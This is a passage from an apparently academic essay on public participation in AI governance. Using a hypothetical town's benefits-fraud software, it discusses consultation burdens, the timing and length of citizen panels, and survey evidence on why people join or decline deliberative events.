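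### Whether consultation exploits people

In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) defend a public say over AI, but consider the objection that perhaps organisers shouldn't ask community members to explain, since explaining is so often unpaid and fruitless. They draw much of this objection from the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus. A claimant on a committee may do more for the system's owner than for other claimants if her advice mainly helps the owner introduce the system smoothly. The committee may admit her and then dismiss her as incompetent by its own standards. It may also expect her to keep filling gaps in its knowledge that exist only because earlier committees excluded people like her. Pohlhaus compares this to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will have ramps.

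Johannes Himmelreich, a critic of calls to democratise AI, adds that participation takes time, money and connections, which the worst-off have the least of. An essay in Philosophie InDebate describes epistemic extortion, in which institutions ask marginalised groups to help with projects that will affect them and go ahead with or without their help. Members of these groups can refuse and lose a chance to limit the damage, or help and make the project look better than it is.

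Wielinga and Buijsman reply that organisers can avoid most of this by paying participants, taking what they say seriously, letting them choose which issues to discuss, and recording their views so that others can check what came of them. Officials should also do some of the learning themselves. Paid participation would then, they argue, be no more exploitative than other paid work. Leaving people out would also harm them, because they would have no power over a system that governs their lives.

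Payment answers the complaint about unpaid labour, but it doesn't make anyone believe a claimant or make her story less painful to tell. Wielinga and Buijsman also recommend giving people a say in governing AI rather than designing it, because governance transfers more control and demands less epistemic labour. This change may reduce how much people have to explain, but it could increase how much they have to learn, since deciding whether a system should exist often requires more knowledge than commenting on its features.

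Their defence also rests partly on evidence that people value being heard even when the outcome stays the same. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among group members. Explaining how the algorithm worked didn't make people think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the result did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. People may have felt respected, or they may have looked for a better division and found none, but either way they had the power to change the result. An agency that offered discussion without that power might gain some of the same goodwill, which is what Pandey and Saxena fear.

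Wielinga and Buijsman concede that the worry that people don't feel free to decline an invitation from an institution that decides important things about their lives may never go away completely. The town's benefits office is such an institution. They also hold that it is unfair to ask people to take part when their participation can't be effective, and that officials should then find another way to learn what those people need. By that standard, if the office has already decided to keep its software, it shouldn't ask claimants to describe the weeks they spent without money.

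## How long participation takes and when it can still matter

The later an office asks for advice, the more likely it is to have already decided. But residents who meet early have less evidence to consider, because the software hasn't yet made any mistakes in their town. The timing of a panel therefore affects both what its members can learn and whether learning it is worth the effort.

In the third step of their argument, Birhane and colleagues say that the constant need to learn calls for participation at different times, over different durations and with different groups. They list duration among the features by which to assess any participatory project, but they suggest no particular lengths. The need to learn doesn't establish this step by itself, since an organiser could try to meet it with better teaching on a single weekend. The step also requires that people start with different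 knowledge and that systems keep changing after the weekend.

### Learning, deliberating and following up

Before the decision, a panel member spends time learning how the software works and how it affects people, and then weighing the options with the other members. Afterwards, somebody has to check whether the office kept its promises and whether the software still behaves as it did.

People learn at very different speeds. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who studied mini-publics for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), cite a handbook that recommends information kits of 50 to 200 pages. A resident who reads a page in two minutes can finish 200 pages in under seven hours. Someone who needs five minutes a page, perhaps because it isn't in her first language, needs almost 17 hours. The kit's designers don't expect anyone to read everything, because members will cover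 it all between them. Members can divide the background pages this way, but they all need to read the pages on error rates.

How long people need to prepare depends as much on their experience as on their reading speed. A claimant flagged by the software can skip the session on what happens after a flag, but may want two sessions on percentages. A data scientist can skip the percentages and would learn more from an afternoon in the benefits office. If both get the same two evenings, each sits through one they don't need. The organiser could open the learning stage early, repeat each session at different hours, and bring everyone together only for the discussion, which people can't do separately.

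### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about timing. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, businesses, workers and other technologies have adapted to the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover and correct cheaply, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma.

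The town's office could convene its panel before it buys the software, during a three-month trial, or after two years of use.

| When the panel meets | What it can know | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | The vendor's results from other places, and how well the town's caseworkers do now | Whether to buy anything, from whom, and on what terms |
| During the trial | How many local people the software flags, and from which groups | Whether to go on, the threshold for flagging, and any terms still open |
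| After two years | What happened to flagged people, and how staff use the scores in practice | The threshold, the notice and the appeals procedure, and the contract when it comes up for renewal |

A trial can measure some of the software's error rates more precisely than others. Suppose a trial covers 1,000 claims and the office investigates all of them, flagged or not. At the error rates used earlier, the office would expect to find 20 frauds, of which the software caught 16, and 98 false flags among 980 honest claims. That is enough to place the false-flag rate between about 8% and 12%. But 20 frauds are too few to measure precisely the share that the software catches, which could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The office would also expect 40 false flags among 100 honest claimants with irregular incomes, compared with 58 among the other 880. This gap is far too large to be due to chance,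 and the town could discover it after 40 of these people had been falsely flagged instead of 400.

An early panel can get some information that a later one can't. Before the software arrives, the office can count how many frauds its caseworkers find and how many honest people they investigate. Two years later, those caseworkers may have left or grown used to following the scores, and then nobody can repeat the count. An early panel can also help a later one by asking for a contract that the office can leave after a year, the kind of reversible choice Collingridge favoured. The town regains much of its original freedom when the contract expires, as long as the panel reports before the office signs the renewal.

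Amsterdam, for example, tested Smart Check in a pilot and abandoned it before putting it into general use.

Setting up a panel also takes time. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that most processes take six to seven months, including recruitment and preparation. If the town's office began recruiting on the first day of a three-month trial, the panel would report three or four months after the trial ended. Officials then need time to respond. In Melbourne in 2014, 43 residents met six times over four months to advise on the city's ten-year plan. The council reviewed their advice for another seven months before accepting 10 of their 11 recommendations.

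### When developers ask

Many companies ask outsiders for their views only after deciding what the system is for. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 130 AI practitioners and interviews with 10. Survey respondents most often mentioned involving outsiders through prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%). Eight of the 10 interviewees said that most outside involvement came late in development. None of the interviewees had set a system's objective together with its users or others it would affect, and only three had used outsiders' views to check an objective that managers had set. The interviewees were mostly men based in Britain, and the researchers recruited people for a study of stakeholder involvement, so companies less interested in the topic may ask for outsiders' views even less.

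Lack of time is part of the reason. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023) draws on 12 interviews, nine of them with practitioners from commercial AI labs. They described tight delivery schedules with little room for anything else, and one said that in product teams "your goal is to ship product". When labs did consult people, they usually wanted quick comments on an existing product or research decision.

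Bondre points out that participants can hardly conclude that a system shouldn't be built when the funding and timetable depend on delivering it. She cites a Danish job placement project in which data scientists planned to profile individuals, but caseworkers thought the real problem was how the service was organised. A usability test would have come too late for them to raise that objection.

Academic projects face similar pressure. For *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) interviewed five researchers who had recruited people for AI projects. One regretted leaving out a group with a stake in the system, but said that dealing with the practical obstacles to including it could have added years to the study.

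### How long panels last

Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė analysed 289 cases from 1986 to 2019. On average, participants met for 3.7 full days spread over 6.6 weeks. The database excludes anything shorter than one full day of face-to-face discussion, which would leave out many ordinary consultations.

Recent panels on AI have been fairly short. In *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), Belgium's presidency of the EU Council presented the work of 60 people, drawn by lot, who met on three weekends between February and April 2024. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland who met for four days in November 2025.

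| Process | Days of meetings | Time from first to last meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll (OECD average) | 1.6 | Under a week |
| Citizens' jury or panel (OECD average) | 4.1 | 5 weeks |
| Ongoing citizens' panel (OECD average) | 11 | 104 weeks |
| Citizens' assembly (OECD average) | 18.8 | 47 weeks |
| Belgian AI panel, 2024 | Three weekends | February to April |
| Swiss AI assembly, 2025 | 4 | 16 days |

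The People's Panel on AI, an earlier panel in England, made its recommendations after one week (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). The OECD's *Executive summary* of its good-practice principles recommends at least four full days in person, and the Swiss assembly met for exactly four. Its members spent the first day mainly learning and getting to know each other, which left three days to write 20 proposals on subjects ranging from copyright to cybercrime. The town's panel has only one piece of software to consider, so four days would give it much more time for its subject.

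The panel could meet for longer, but every extra day makes it harder for some people to stay. Suppose that 10 of the 25 residents work irregular shifts, and that each meeting day the panel loses 10% of its remaining shift workers but only 2% of everyone else. After four days, the length of a typical jury, about 7 of the 20 people left would be shift workers. After 19 days, the length of a typical assembly, only about 1 in 9 would be. The remaining members would know far more about the software but far less about irregular earnings, which cause many of its mistakes.

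Real drop-out may be lower than this. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė give no overall rate, but they cite evidence that fewer people leave when officials have committed to taking the results seriously. Many people drop out before the first meeting. At the G1000, a one-day citizens' summit in Brussels in 2011, about 30% of those who had confirmed didn't take part, leaving 704 participants.

In the Swiss case, requiring four free days changed the pool of candidates. The organisers wrote to 7,000 addresses and received 734 completed questionnaires. Of the respondents, 177 were interested and free on all four days. About 44% of the respondents had a university-level education, compared with 49% of those available. The share who placed themselves clearly on the political right fell from 11% to 7%. The organisers adjusted the final draw to correct such differences, and 37.5% of the 40 members had a university-level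 education.

Organisers with enough volunteers can correct for education or age when they choose a panel, but they can't correct for free time in the same way, since everyone they choose has to have it. Replacing people who leave halfway is also difficult, because the newcomers will have missed the teaching.

Spreading the days out helps some people and hurts others. Meeting four days in a row may require a week off work, but a sick child or a changed shift is less likely to interfere. Gaps between meetings give slower readers time to catch up and the office time to find figures that members ask for.

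### When a group stops looking for information

Most panels fix the number of witnesses and hours in advance. Members could instead hear one witness, decide what they still needed to know, and continue until they were satisfied. Reshidi and colleagues, in *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, compared these two approaches in laboratory experiments with individuals and groups. People who had to fix the amount of information in advance collected too much.

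The coloured jar described earlier illustrates why going step by step saves effort. Each ball has a 70% chance of matching the jar. Someone who looks at five balls and picks the more common colour is right about 84% of the time. Someone who stops as soon as one colour is two balls ahead is just as accurate, but needs only about three and a half balls on average. As long as she keeps to this rule, her accuracy is the same whether she stops early or late. If she loses patience and settles for a lead of one, her accuracy falls to 70%.

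Something like this happened in the experiments, where decisions became less accurate the longer people had been collecting information. Groups that used majority rule made especially hasty and inaccurate decisions. This may be partly because a majority can decide while others still have doubts. Even so, people were better off collecting information step by step than fixing beforehand how much to collect, particularly when the decision had to be unanimous.

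These results support letting the town's panel call further witnesses. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that participants could request information or invite speakers in only 35% of the cases with data on learning. The results also support not letting a bare majority end the hearings. But if ending them required unanimity, one doubtful member could keep the other 24 for another evening, and the shift workers would be the most likely to miss it. In the experiment by Elbittar and colleagues, members also bought less information under unanimity, so the rule's effect seems to depend on how a group gathers information.

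### How quickly knowledge goes out of date

What the panel learns describes the software at one moment. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, calls AI systems "never finished" because new data, model updates and expansion to new uses keep changing them. It gives no figures for how often systems change, and the interval must vary widely. If the town's vendor updates the software every three months, the software will have changed twice by the time an ordinary panel has formed, met and reported.

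Suppose an update raises the share of frauds caught from 80% to 90%, but raises the share of honest claims flagged from 10% to 15%. The software would then flag 180 frauds and 1,470 honest claims, so 11% of flags would be right instead of 14%. Knowledge of the software can go out of date even if the vendor changes nothing. If the share of fraudulent claims fell from 2% to 1%, the original software would flag 80 frauds and 990 honest claims, and 7% of its flags would be right.

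A resident who had memorised "one flag in seven" would be wrong in both cases. But she would still know how to work out the new figure, why most flagged people are honest, and which groups to ask about. Her view of how many false accusations are acceptable would probably be the same. She could catch up in an hour or two if the office sent her the new numbers.

Panels with broader subjects face the same problem. The Belgian panel approved its text on 21 April 2024. Three weeks later, OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model designed for spoken conversation at close to human speed. Part of what members had learned about chatbots was now out of date, but their request for more public information and their worry about a few companies holding too much power were not. The members had noticed a large gap between what citizens know about AI and the speed of its rollout. The Swiss assembly thought AI might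 be developing "too rapidly for the pace of politics".

### After the launch

Someone has to keep watching a system to notice outdated knowledge, but many projects end too soon for that. The OECD.AI article reports from its author's fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines that even highly participatory projects often dissolved after launch. Control then went back to whoever had built or commissioned the system, and the communities that had helped design it had little influence over later changes.

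This is one researcher's account, without a count of projects, but other evidence supports it. Three of the five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed said non-profit groups had stopped using the tools the researchers built for them. In some cases the researchers had moved to other universities, and in others the group had changed how it collected data, which made the tool obsolete. One interviewee said there is little funding for maintaining systems. However, Kim and colleagues also reviewed 37 participatory projects, and many involved people during deployment and monitoring. They chose these projects for their variety, so the share involving people at those stages may not be typical.

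In Malawi, a team from New York University and local partners is trying to avoid such an ending. They are building a system for reporting crises by voice, and they want community councils to oversee its data, its updates and decisions about where to use it. The councils need money for travel, translation and payments to members, and according to the OECD.AI article, these costs exceed a typical AI development budget. The councils also work slowly, while emergencies require quick decisions. If the councils' funding runs out after two years, the system may keep running without their oversight.

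### Standing bodies and one-off panels

A standing panel can greatly reduce the time members spend learning. Suppose the town reviews the software when buying it and five more times over the next three years. A newcomer needs 20 hours to learn the subject, as before, and a returning member needs two to catch up. Six separate panels of 25 people would spend 3,000 hours learning, while a standing panel of 25 would spend 750. If the standing panel replaced eight members after each of the first two years, its total would still be only about 1,040 hours.

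A standing panel could also meet within weeks of an update, because the office would already have recruited its members. Since members expect to return, they have more reason to learn things that will be useful later.

But residents who meet the same officials for three years may come to think more like them, as the AIDS activists who sat on research committees came to think more like the researchers. A three-year commitment also deters people who can't predict their working hours three weeks ahead. Six separate panels would give 150 residents a say, while the standing panel would include 41, counting replacements.

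Permanent panels also need time to get started. Britain's Government Digital Service has a standing panel of outside experts on responsible AI. According to GDS (2026), its first meeting, in March 2026, covered how the panel would work, what it should achieve in its first year and how to build a shared understanding. If experts need a meeting to discuss these things, residents will need at least as much time.

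Governments are slowly creating more standing bodies for public participation. The OECD's *Innovative public participation* counts 41 institutionalised arrangements by 2023, up from 22 in 2020. They are still a small minority. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* lists 19 permanent cases alongside 148 deliberative processes recorded between 2021 and 2023. According to the same report, permanence should help participation continue past the next election and bring economies of scale. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call in June 2026 for a permanent, properly funded citizens' assembly on AI in the United Kingdom.

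An institution can be permanent without anyone in it following a particular AI system. *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) describes the fourth round of Brussels' recurring citizens' assembly on climate, in which about 65 residents were to consider digital technology in autumn 2026. The organisers can reuse their experience of running such meetings, but what residents learned about an earlier theme won't help them much with data centres.

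Whether a large new panel or a small standing group is better depends on the question. Whether software should ever score people who claim benefits is mainly a question of values, and a large new panel can answer it without following every update. A small standing group is better placed to notice that false flags rose last month. The two can also work together, as in the German-speaking part of Belgium, where a permanent citizens' council chooses subjects for temporary assemblies and follows up on their recommendations. A similar group in the town could read the quarterly figures and ask for a full panel when the office wanted to use the scores for something new.

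All these arrangements try to help participants keep up with the technology. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) instead proposes that a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and national governments, decide how fast the most advanced systems should be developed. The town could try this on a small scale by requiring the vendor to hold back each update until the standing group had seen its error rates. The contract would have to exempt urgent security fixes, and the group would then have to learn enough to tell when the vendor was abusing the exemption.

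## Why people join, decline or leave

Even if a town holds its panel at the right time and for the right number of days, few residents may come. Birhane and colleagues conclude that organisers can't rely on simple assumptions about why people engage, but they don't list any. Three such assumptions are that people come for money, that they come because the decision affects them, and that they come out of civic duty. If any one of these explained everything, organisers could predict who would join and would know how to attract more people.

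| Assumed motive | Who should join | What should change attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Money | People for whom the payment is large compared with their usual earnings | The size of the payment |
| Being affected | Claimants and others with a lot to gain or lose | The topic |
| Civic duty | People who already vote and volunteer | Very little about the particular event |

None of these involves difficulty. If difficulty also matters, we would expect some people with the right motive to stay away because they doubt they know enough, and some of them to say so.

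### Who agrees and who turns up

For *Who Wants To Deliberate—And Why?* (2010), Neblo, Esterling and colleagues surveyed two national samples of Americans in 2006. They asked people in the first sample how interested they would be in a session where citizens discuss public issues, and randomly varied the description. The session would last an hour or a day, take place online or in person, and pay $25 or nothing. Some descriptions included a local official or the respondent's member of Congress.

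Interest was high, with 54% of people saying they were extremely or quite interested, 29% somewhat interested, and 17% with little or no interest. Offering $25 raised interest by about 0.12 points on a five-point scale, and offering the chance to talk with a member of Congress raised it by 0.14. The time required made no clear difference, though people may not have pictured what giving up a whole day would involve.

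Average interest also showed no clear difference between immigration and "important issues" in general as the subject. Hispanic respondents did not react to the topic differently from other respondents, which is some evidence that the average does not hide a rise in interest among people with a stake in immigration and a fall among others.

Younger people, ethnic minorities and people with lower incomes were more interested than others in taking part. This reverses the usual pattern in voting and party politics, and it counts against the civic-duty assumption. Neblo and colleagues conclude that such sessions attract people as a partial alternative to party politics.

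The second sample received a real invitation to discuss immigration online with their own member of Congress. Participants had to complete four surveys, read background material and be free for a particular hour. Of those invited, 65% agreed, and 34% of those the researchers then assigned to a session attended. At these rates, an organiser who offered a place to everyone who agreed could expect about 22 people to attend for every 100 invited. A letter from a benefits office would probably draw fewer, because the people in this sample already belonged to a survey panel and were used to researchers' requests.

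People with jobs were less willing to take part, while people with young children were more willing. Once people had agreed, it was mostly chance whether they came. The clearest exception was that people with more political efficacy, the sense that they can understand politics and have some effect on it, were more likely to turn up. This fits the idea that the knowledge burden deters people, but efficacy also includes confidence that somebody will listen, which could explain the result instead.

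The same research included a further survey of 404 people, in which 62% said they would be more interested in politics if self-serving officials and special interests had less influence, while 8% said they would be less interested. This casts doubt on the argument by the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse that most Americans dislike politics and get involved only to keep corrupt politicians in check. If they were right, people should lose interest as politics becomes cleaner.

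People who wanted politicians to stop talking and act were less interested than others in a hypothetical meeting with their member of Congress, but more willing than others to accept a real invitation. Neblo and colleagues suggest that the real invitation persuaded them that this politician, at least, wanted to listen. An invitation from a policy expert had no such effect.

Jacquet (2019), in *The Role and the Future of Deliberative Mini-publics*, found that people who joined mini-publics wanted company and a chance to learn as well as to do their civic duty, so the need to learn attracts some people.

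### What people say when they decline

The 17% of Neblo's first sample who had little or no interest could give more than one reason why. The last column of the table multiplies the share of them who gave each reason by 17% to estimate how common that reason was in the whole sample.

| Reason | Share of uninterested people | Share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|
| Do not know enough to participate | 42% | 7% |
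| Too busy | 31% | 5% |
| Dislike conflict | 29% | 5% |
| Will not lead to a binding decision | 26% | 4% |
| Impossible to discuss politics rationally | 17% | 3% |
| Political views are private | 15% | 3% |
| No interest in politics | 15% | 3% |
| Everyone already knows what to do | 4% | 1% |

This is the most direct evidence that the burden keeps people away. Lack of knowledge was the most common reason for declining, well ahead of lack of time. It also fits the earlier definition of a distorted incentive. But only about one person in 14 gave this reason, and the event they declined was hypothetical. The question also didn't mention any briefing, so some may have assumed they would need to arrive already informed.

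Interviews with people who declined real invitations give a different order of reasons. For *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, Jacquet (2017) interviewed 34 Belgians who had turned down one of three events: the G1000 summit in Brussels, a weekend on the future of a small municipality, or a provincial panel on climate policy that met on three weekends. Only about 3% of the people invited had accepted. The organisers paid travel costs and arranged childcare but offered no fee.

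Jacquet sorted the refusals into six kinds, and one person could give several. Three came up in more than ten interviews each:

- People wanted to keep their free time for family or work.
- They had something else planned for that day.
- They thought the event would have no effect.

The other three came up less often. Some people felt incompetent, some disliked public meetings, and some rejected politics altogether.

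A construction worker who felt incompetent would have given his opinion on a new roundabout, but not on how to organise social security. A woman of 28 expected to get lost in words that were "not adapted to people like us". A retired man disliked public meetings because he had once said something stupid at one and the audience had mocked him. His reluctance resembles a lack of knowledge, but a good briefing might not remove it, because he was afraid of being judged.

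Lack of knowledge was the most common reason in the American survey, ahead of "too busy", which Jacquet describes as the main one. The two studies' results still differ, partly because of how the researchers asked. The Belgian interviewees had turned down a real event, which could clash with a commitment such as a wedding, while the American survey asked about a hypothetical one. The Belgians were also willing to spend at least 45 minutes discussing their refusal with a political scientist, and more than half had gone to university or college. People who feel unable to talk about politics are likely to avoid such an interview, so the 34 interviews may understate how common that feeling is.

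The reason people give for declining can also hide another. Some of the Belgians admitted that a prior engagement had given them an easy excuse. A resident who tells the benefits office that she is busy may have an evening free for a meeting but not the 20 hours she would need to understand the software. The office would record a lack of time, but shortening the meeting would not persuade her to join. Conversely, someone who says "I don't know enough" may find the work dull and want to decline politely.

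Neither study concerned AI. The climate panel and the social security debate were demanding, but most people have some everyday experience of weather and taxes. Lack of knowledge may well deter more people when the subject is software, though nobody has yet counted how many people decline to join a panel like the town's.

### An invitation that sounds easier

An organiser can make the task sound easier and see whether more people accept, instead of asking them for their reasons. Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues did this with 14,999 Austrians in August 2023 (*Representative Personalities?*). The invitations were for a one-day assembly in each of Austria's nine states, on what to learn from the pandemic for future crises. The national statistics office sent each person one of three letters, chosen at random. The standard letter asked for ideas and proposed solutions. Another asked for experiences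 and problems. The third said that views differ and that personal perspectives count.

The draft explains its predictions with a simple model, in which a person takes part if

a(b + w) ≥ c

where b is what her contribution would be worth to her through a better result, w is the satisfaction she gets from helping, c is the cost of attending, and a is how able she feels to contribute. A more demanding letter lowers a. Because a multiplies both b and w, self-doubt weakens a person's stake and her sense of duty together, and halving her confidence has the same effect as doubling the cost.

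Suppose a claimant values the better result at $80 and the satisfaction of helping at $40, and a day at the panel costs her $60 in time and trouble. If she feels fully able to contribute (a = 1), the benefits total $120 and she accepts. If the letter leaves her feeling only 40% able (a = 0.4), they fall to $48 and she declines. An organiser might conclude that she didn't care about the decision, although her stake is the same in both cases.

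The third letter produced about 17% more acceptances than the standard one. The letter about experiences made no clear difference to the number of acceptances, but the people who accepted it reported more harm to their health and careers from the pandemic than those who accepted the standard letter, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. So a personal stake does matter to some people, and an organiser can appeal to it.

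The third letter also attracted people with a weaker sense of control over their own lives. They scored 0.13 to 0.18 points lower out of 5 than members who had received the standard letter. Assembly members overall scored 3.95, compared with 3.50 in a survey of the public, although that survey targeted people under 60 and older people tend to score slightly higher. The standard letter therefore seems to select people who already believe their efforts make a difference.

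The letters differed in more than difficulty. The third also said it was important to give a voice to people who had rarely been heard, so it may have worked by making people feel welcome. The result also depends on the method of analysis. It comes from weighting each state by its population, and another analysis in the draft's appendix finds an effect less than half as large, which could be due to chance.

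Schooling had a much larger effect than the letter's wording. People with the Austrian high-school diploma had about 2.4 times the odds of accepting. They made up 21% of those invited, which implies they would make up nearly 40% of those who accepted. Bechtold and colleagues expected the easier letter to help most among people without the diploma, but their analysis doesn't separate the effect of the letter from that of schooling.

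For a cleaner test, the town could send half the residents an invitation promising that staff would teach everything needed during the sessions, and the other half an otherwise identical invitation that instead mentioned 60 pages of reading. If claimants accepted equally often in both groups, that would mean the prospect of studying was not keeping them away.

### Who comes when anyone may attend

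In most Swiss municipalities, every adult citizen may attend, without an invitation, an assembly that passes local laws and approves the budget. In *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies*, Kübler and Rochat surveyed 2,710 people in three of these municipalities, all in the canton of Glarus, about how often they had attended in the past five years. Typically, 4% to 5% of those entitled to attend there do so.

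In their data, homeowners, who have a stake in local taxes and land use, had about 50% higher odds of attending more often than other residents with similar characteristics. People who felt competent in politics also attended more often, and a difference of about three points on a nine-point scale of competence had roughly the same effect as owning a home. Interest in local politics mattered much more than either, multiplying the odds by about 3.5. A university-level education made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for these characteristics.

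Stake and confidence both seem to matter, but the survey can't show which matters more. Owning a home is a crude sign of a stake, since homeowners also tend to be wealthier and the analysis did not include income. Confidence may result from attendance, because people who sit through ten assemblies learn how they work. The survey also measured how competent people felt and did not test what they knew.

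In Glarus, the same people often had both a larger stake and more confidence in their own competence. Of those who almost always attended, 83% owned their homes, compared with 49% of those who never attended, and they also rated their own competence higher. The town's panel could easily differ, because the residents with the most at stake are claimants, and many of them may feel less able to discuss software than a retired accountant who has never claimed anything. An open hearing on the fraud software could therefore attract mostly confident people with little at stake.

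### Whether payment widens or narrows participation

The American and Swiss studies seem to disagree about rewards. An offer of $25 made Americans more interested. In the Swiss study, Kübler and Rochat showed each respondent pairs of imaginary assemblies that offered drinks and snacks afterwards, a personal gift or neither, and asked which one they would rather go to. Drinks and snacks made people more likely to choose an assembly, and gifts made them less likely.

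Kübler and Rochat think people regard attendance as a civic duty and dislike mixing it with material benefits. Economists call it crowding out when a reward weakens a motive the person already had. The gift put off both regular attenders and people who rarely go. The drinks appealed only to those who rarely go, perhaps because drinks made the assembly look more like a social occasion.

The size of a reward might explain the difference. The Austrian model has no payment in it, but one can add a payment P to the benefits:

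a(b + w) + P ≥ c

For the claimant who feels 40% able to contribute, an unpaid day is worth $48 and costs $60. If any reward halved the satisfaction she gets from helping, that satisfaction would fall from $40 to $20.

| Reward | Worth of attending | Does she attend? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $48 | No |
| $5 voucher | $45 | No |
| $15 | $55 | No |
| $25 | $65 | Yes |

The voucher makes her less inclined to come than no reward would, but $25 more than makes up for the motivation it takes away. A payment is also worth as much to people who doubt themselves as to those who don't, because its value isn't multiplied by a. This is a reason to expect a proper fee to widen participation, particularly among people intimidated by the subject.

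The figures are invented, and neither study asked people to accept or refuse actual money. The American survey did not report whether $25 attracted a different mix of people, which matters more to an organiser than a small rise in average interest. The Swiss respondents had a legal right to make binding decisions in their own municipality, and might think differently about a fee for advising a benefits office. The paid juries in Manchester and Coventry drew more than 12 applicants per place, but there were no unpaid juries to compare them with.

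A day spent discussing public issues can be worthwhile even if organisers have to pay people to attend, because attending, like studying, takes one person's time for a benefit that everyone shares. The legal scholar Richard Posner argued instead that organisers wouldn't have to pay people if the day were worthwhile.

### People who join and then leave

Someone who accepts an invitation may discover only later how much there is to learn. In *Not For Me*, Waycott, Vetere and colleagues studied older Australians who tried a tablet application for sharing photographs and messages. The participants were in their seventies, eighties and nineties, and their care managers had suggested them because they were socially isolated or at risk of it. Of the 26 who joined, 10 left. Three were ill, two kept their reasons private, and the researchers describe the circumstances of the other five in detail.

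To protect these people's privacy, Waycott and colleagues combined their stories into three partly fictional characters. Abigail, in her nineties, had little energy for the tablet because of pain and eye strain. Martha cared full-time for her husband and came to see the project as one more burden. Victor, a former professional photographer, took a tablet course for older people but couldn't follow the other students' questions. His family advised him to stop because the tablet was hurting his self-esteem.

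All three had some trouble learning to use the device and were afraid of failing, but in each case other factors mattered too. Martha might have managed the tablet with an hour to herself. Victor's experience with cameras and computers hindered him because he expected the tablet to work like them, while some people who had never used a computer learned quickly and stayed. An organiser can't reliably predict from people's backgrounds who will find the learning hardest.

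Abigail's story also suggests that difficulty is easy to miss. She put the tablet in another room and felt guilty, but was reluctant to withdraw formally because that would mean admitting she had found it hard, and she wanted her care manager to think she could live on her own. A benefit claimant might similarly keep quiet to avoid looking confused in front of the office that assesses her. If she stops coming without explanation, the organiser may assume her shifts were the reason.

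This was a trial of a consumer application, and nobody was deciding how to govern the application. The study can show how difficulty combines with illness, caring duties and pride, but ten people who gave up on a tablet are not a sound basis for estimating how often residents would leave a panel on AI.

### Refusal as a choice

People sometimes left because they reasonably disagreed with the project itself. The researchers had assumed that isolated people wanted more contact. Better instructions would not have changed the mind of one woman who left. She agreed that she felt disconnected from society, "but that is a good thing".

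Birhane and colleagues cite this study when they argue that abstaining can itself be a form of participation. They describe the older people as having refused, although all had first agreed to join and tried the application. Their refusal was informative largely because they had tried it and because researchers found out why they refused. A resident who throws away the benefits office's letter because she thinks no machine should score poor people has made a considered choice, but the office can't tell her apart from someone who never opened it. Her abstention affects the decision only if somebody asks her about it or she tells people herself.

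Some of the Belgians had equally clear reasons. One businessman looked up the G1000, found no way it could influence anyone, and preferred an industry network with definite plans. He did not demand that politicians obey the result. According to Jacquet, people who complained about a lack of impact mostly wanted some prospect that the message would reach a wider public. Such a person may know a lot about how decisions are made, and more information about the topic would not persuade him to take part.

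Research fatigue is a reluctance to take part that people learn from repeated requests. Suppose a resident at first thinks the benefits office is equally likely to follow advice at any rate from never to always. Her best estimate of the rate is one half. If she then takes part in three consultations and nothing changes, her estimate should fall to one fifth. The chance of influencing the office now gives her only 40% as much reason to take part as it did the first time, even if the fourth briefing is excellent. She may also remember having to explain her life each time without credit.

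Her reluctance is reasonable, and it isn't distorted as long as her estimate is right. But if new managers have since begun to follow advice, she would accept if she knew. She may have no easy way to find out, in which case she stays away because the office, rather than the software, is hard to learn about.

This kind of distrust can spread to organisers who have done nothing to deserve it. The Belgians who rejected politics altogether did not distinguish between the provincial government's climate panel and the two events that citizens had organised independently. One 64-year-old man thought that politicians consulted people as a communications strategy, and that they listened less the more they consulted. A French poster from May 1968, which Birhane and colleagues reproduce, expresses the same complaint by conjugating the verb "to participate" from "I participate" to "you participate" and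 ending with "they profit".

Taking part doesn't always tire people out. After the online sessions with members of Congress, 96% of participants said they would be interested in a similar session on another issue. They had spent an hour with someone who could vote on the subject, and many said the politician seemed to listen. But these people had been keen enough to attend, and it was probably the first such session for most of them.

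### When a community disagrees with itself

People in a community want different things, but organisers often invite "the community" as though its members all agreed. The town's software flags honest claimants far more often if their incomes are irregular. Suppose the vendor offers a new version that largely ignores changes in earnings and relies more on other signs. It would flag 150 of the 1,000 honest claimants with irregular incomes and 790 of the other 8,800.

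The total number of false flags falls from 980 to 940, so the new version looks slightly better for claimants as a whole. But the chance of being wrongly flagged would fall from 40% to 15% for a claimant with an irregular income and rise from under 7% to 9% for one with a steady income. Both belong to the affected community, and even if both understand the software perfectly, they have good reason to vote differently.

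The panel's advice could then depend on which claimants happen to join. If the office reserved eight seats for honest claimants and filled them by lot, there would be a 42% chance that none would go to someone with an irregular income. The real chance would be higher, because people with unpredictable shifts find it harder to accept a seat. An organiser who had filled all eight seats might still believe that claimants were represented.

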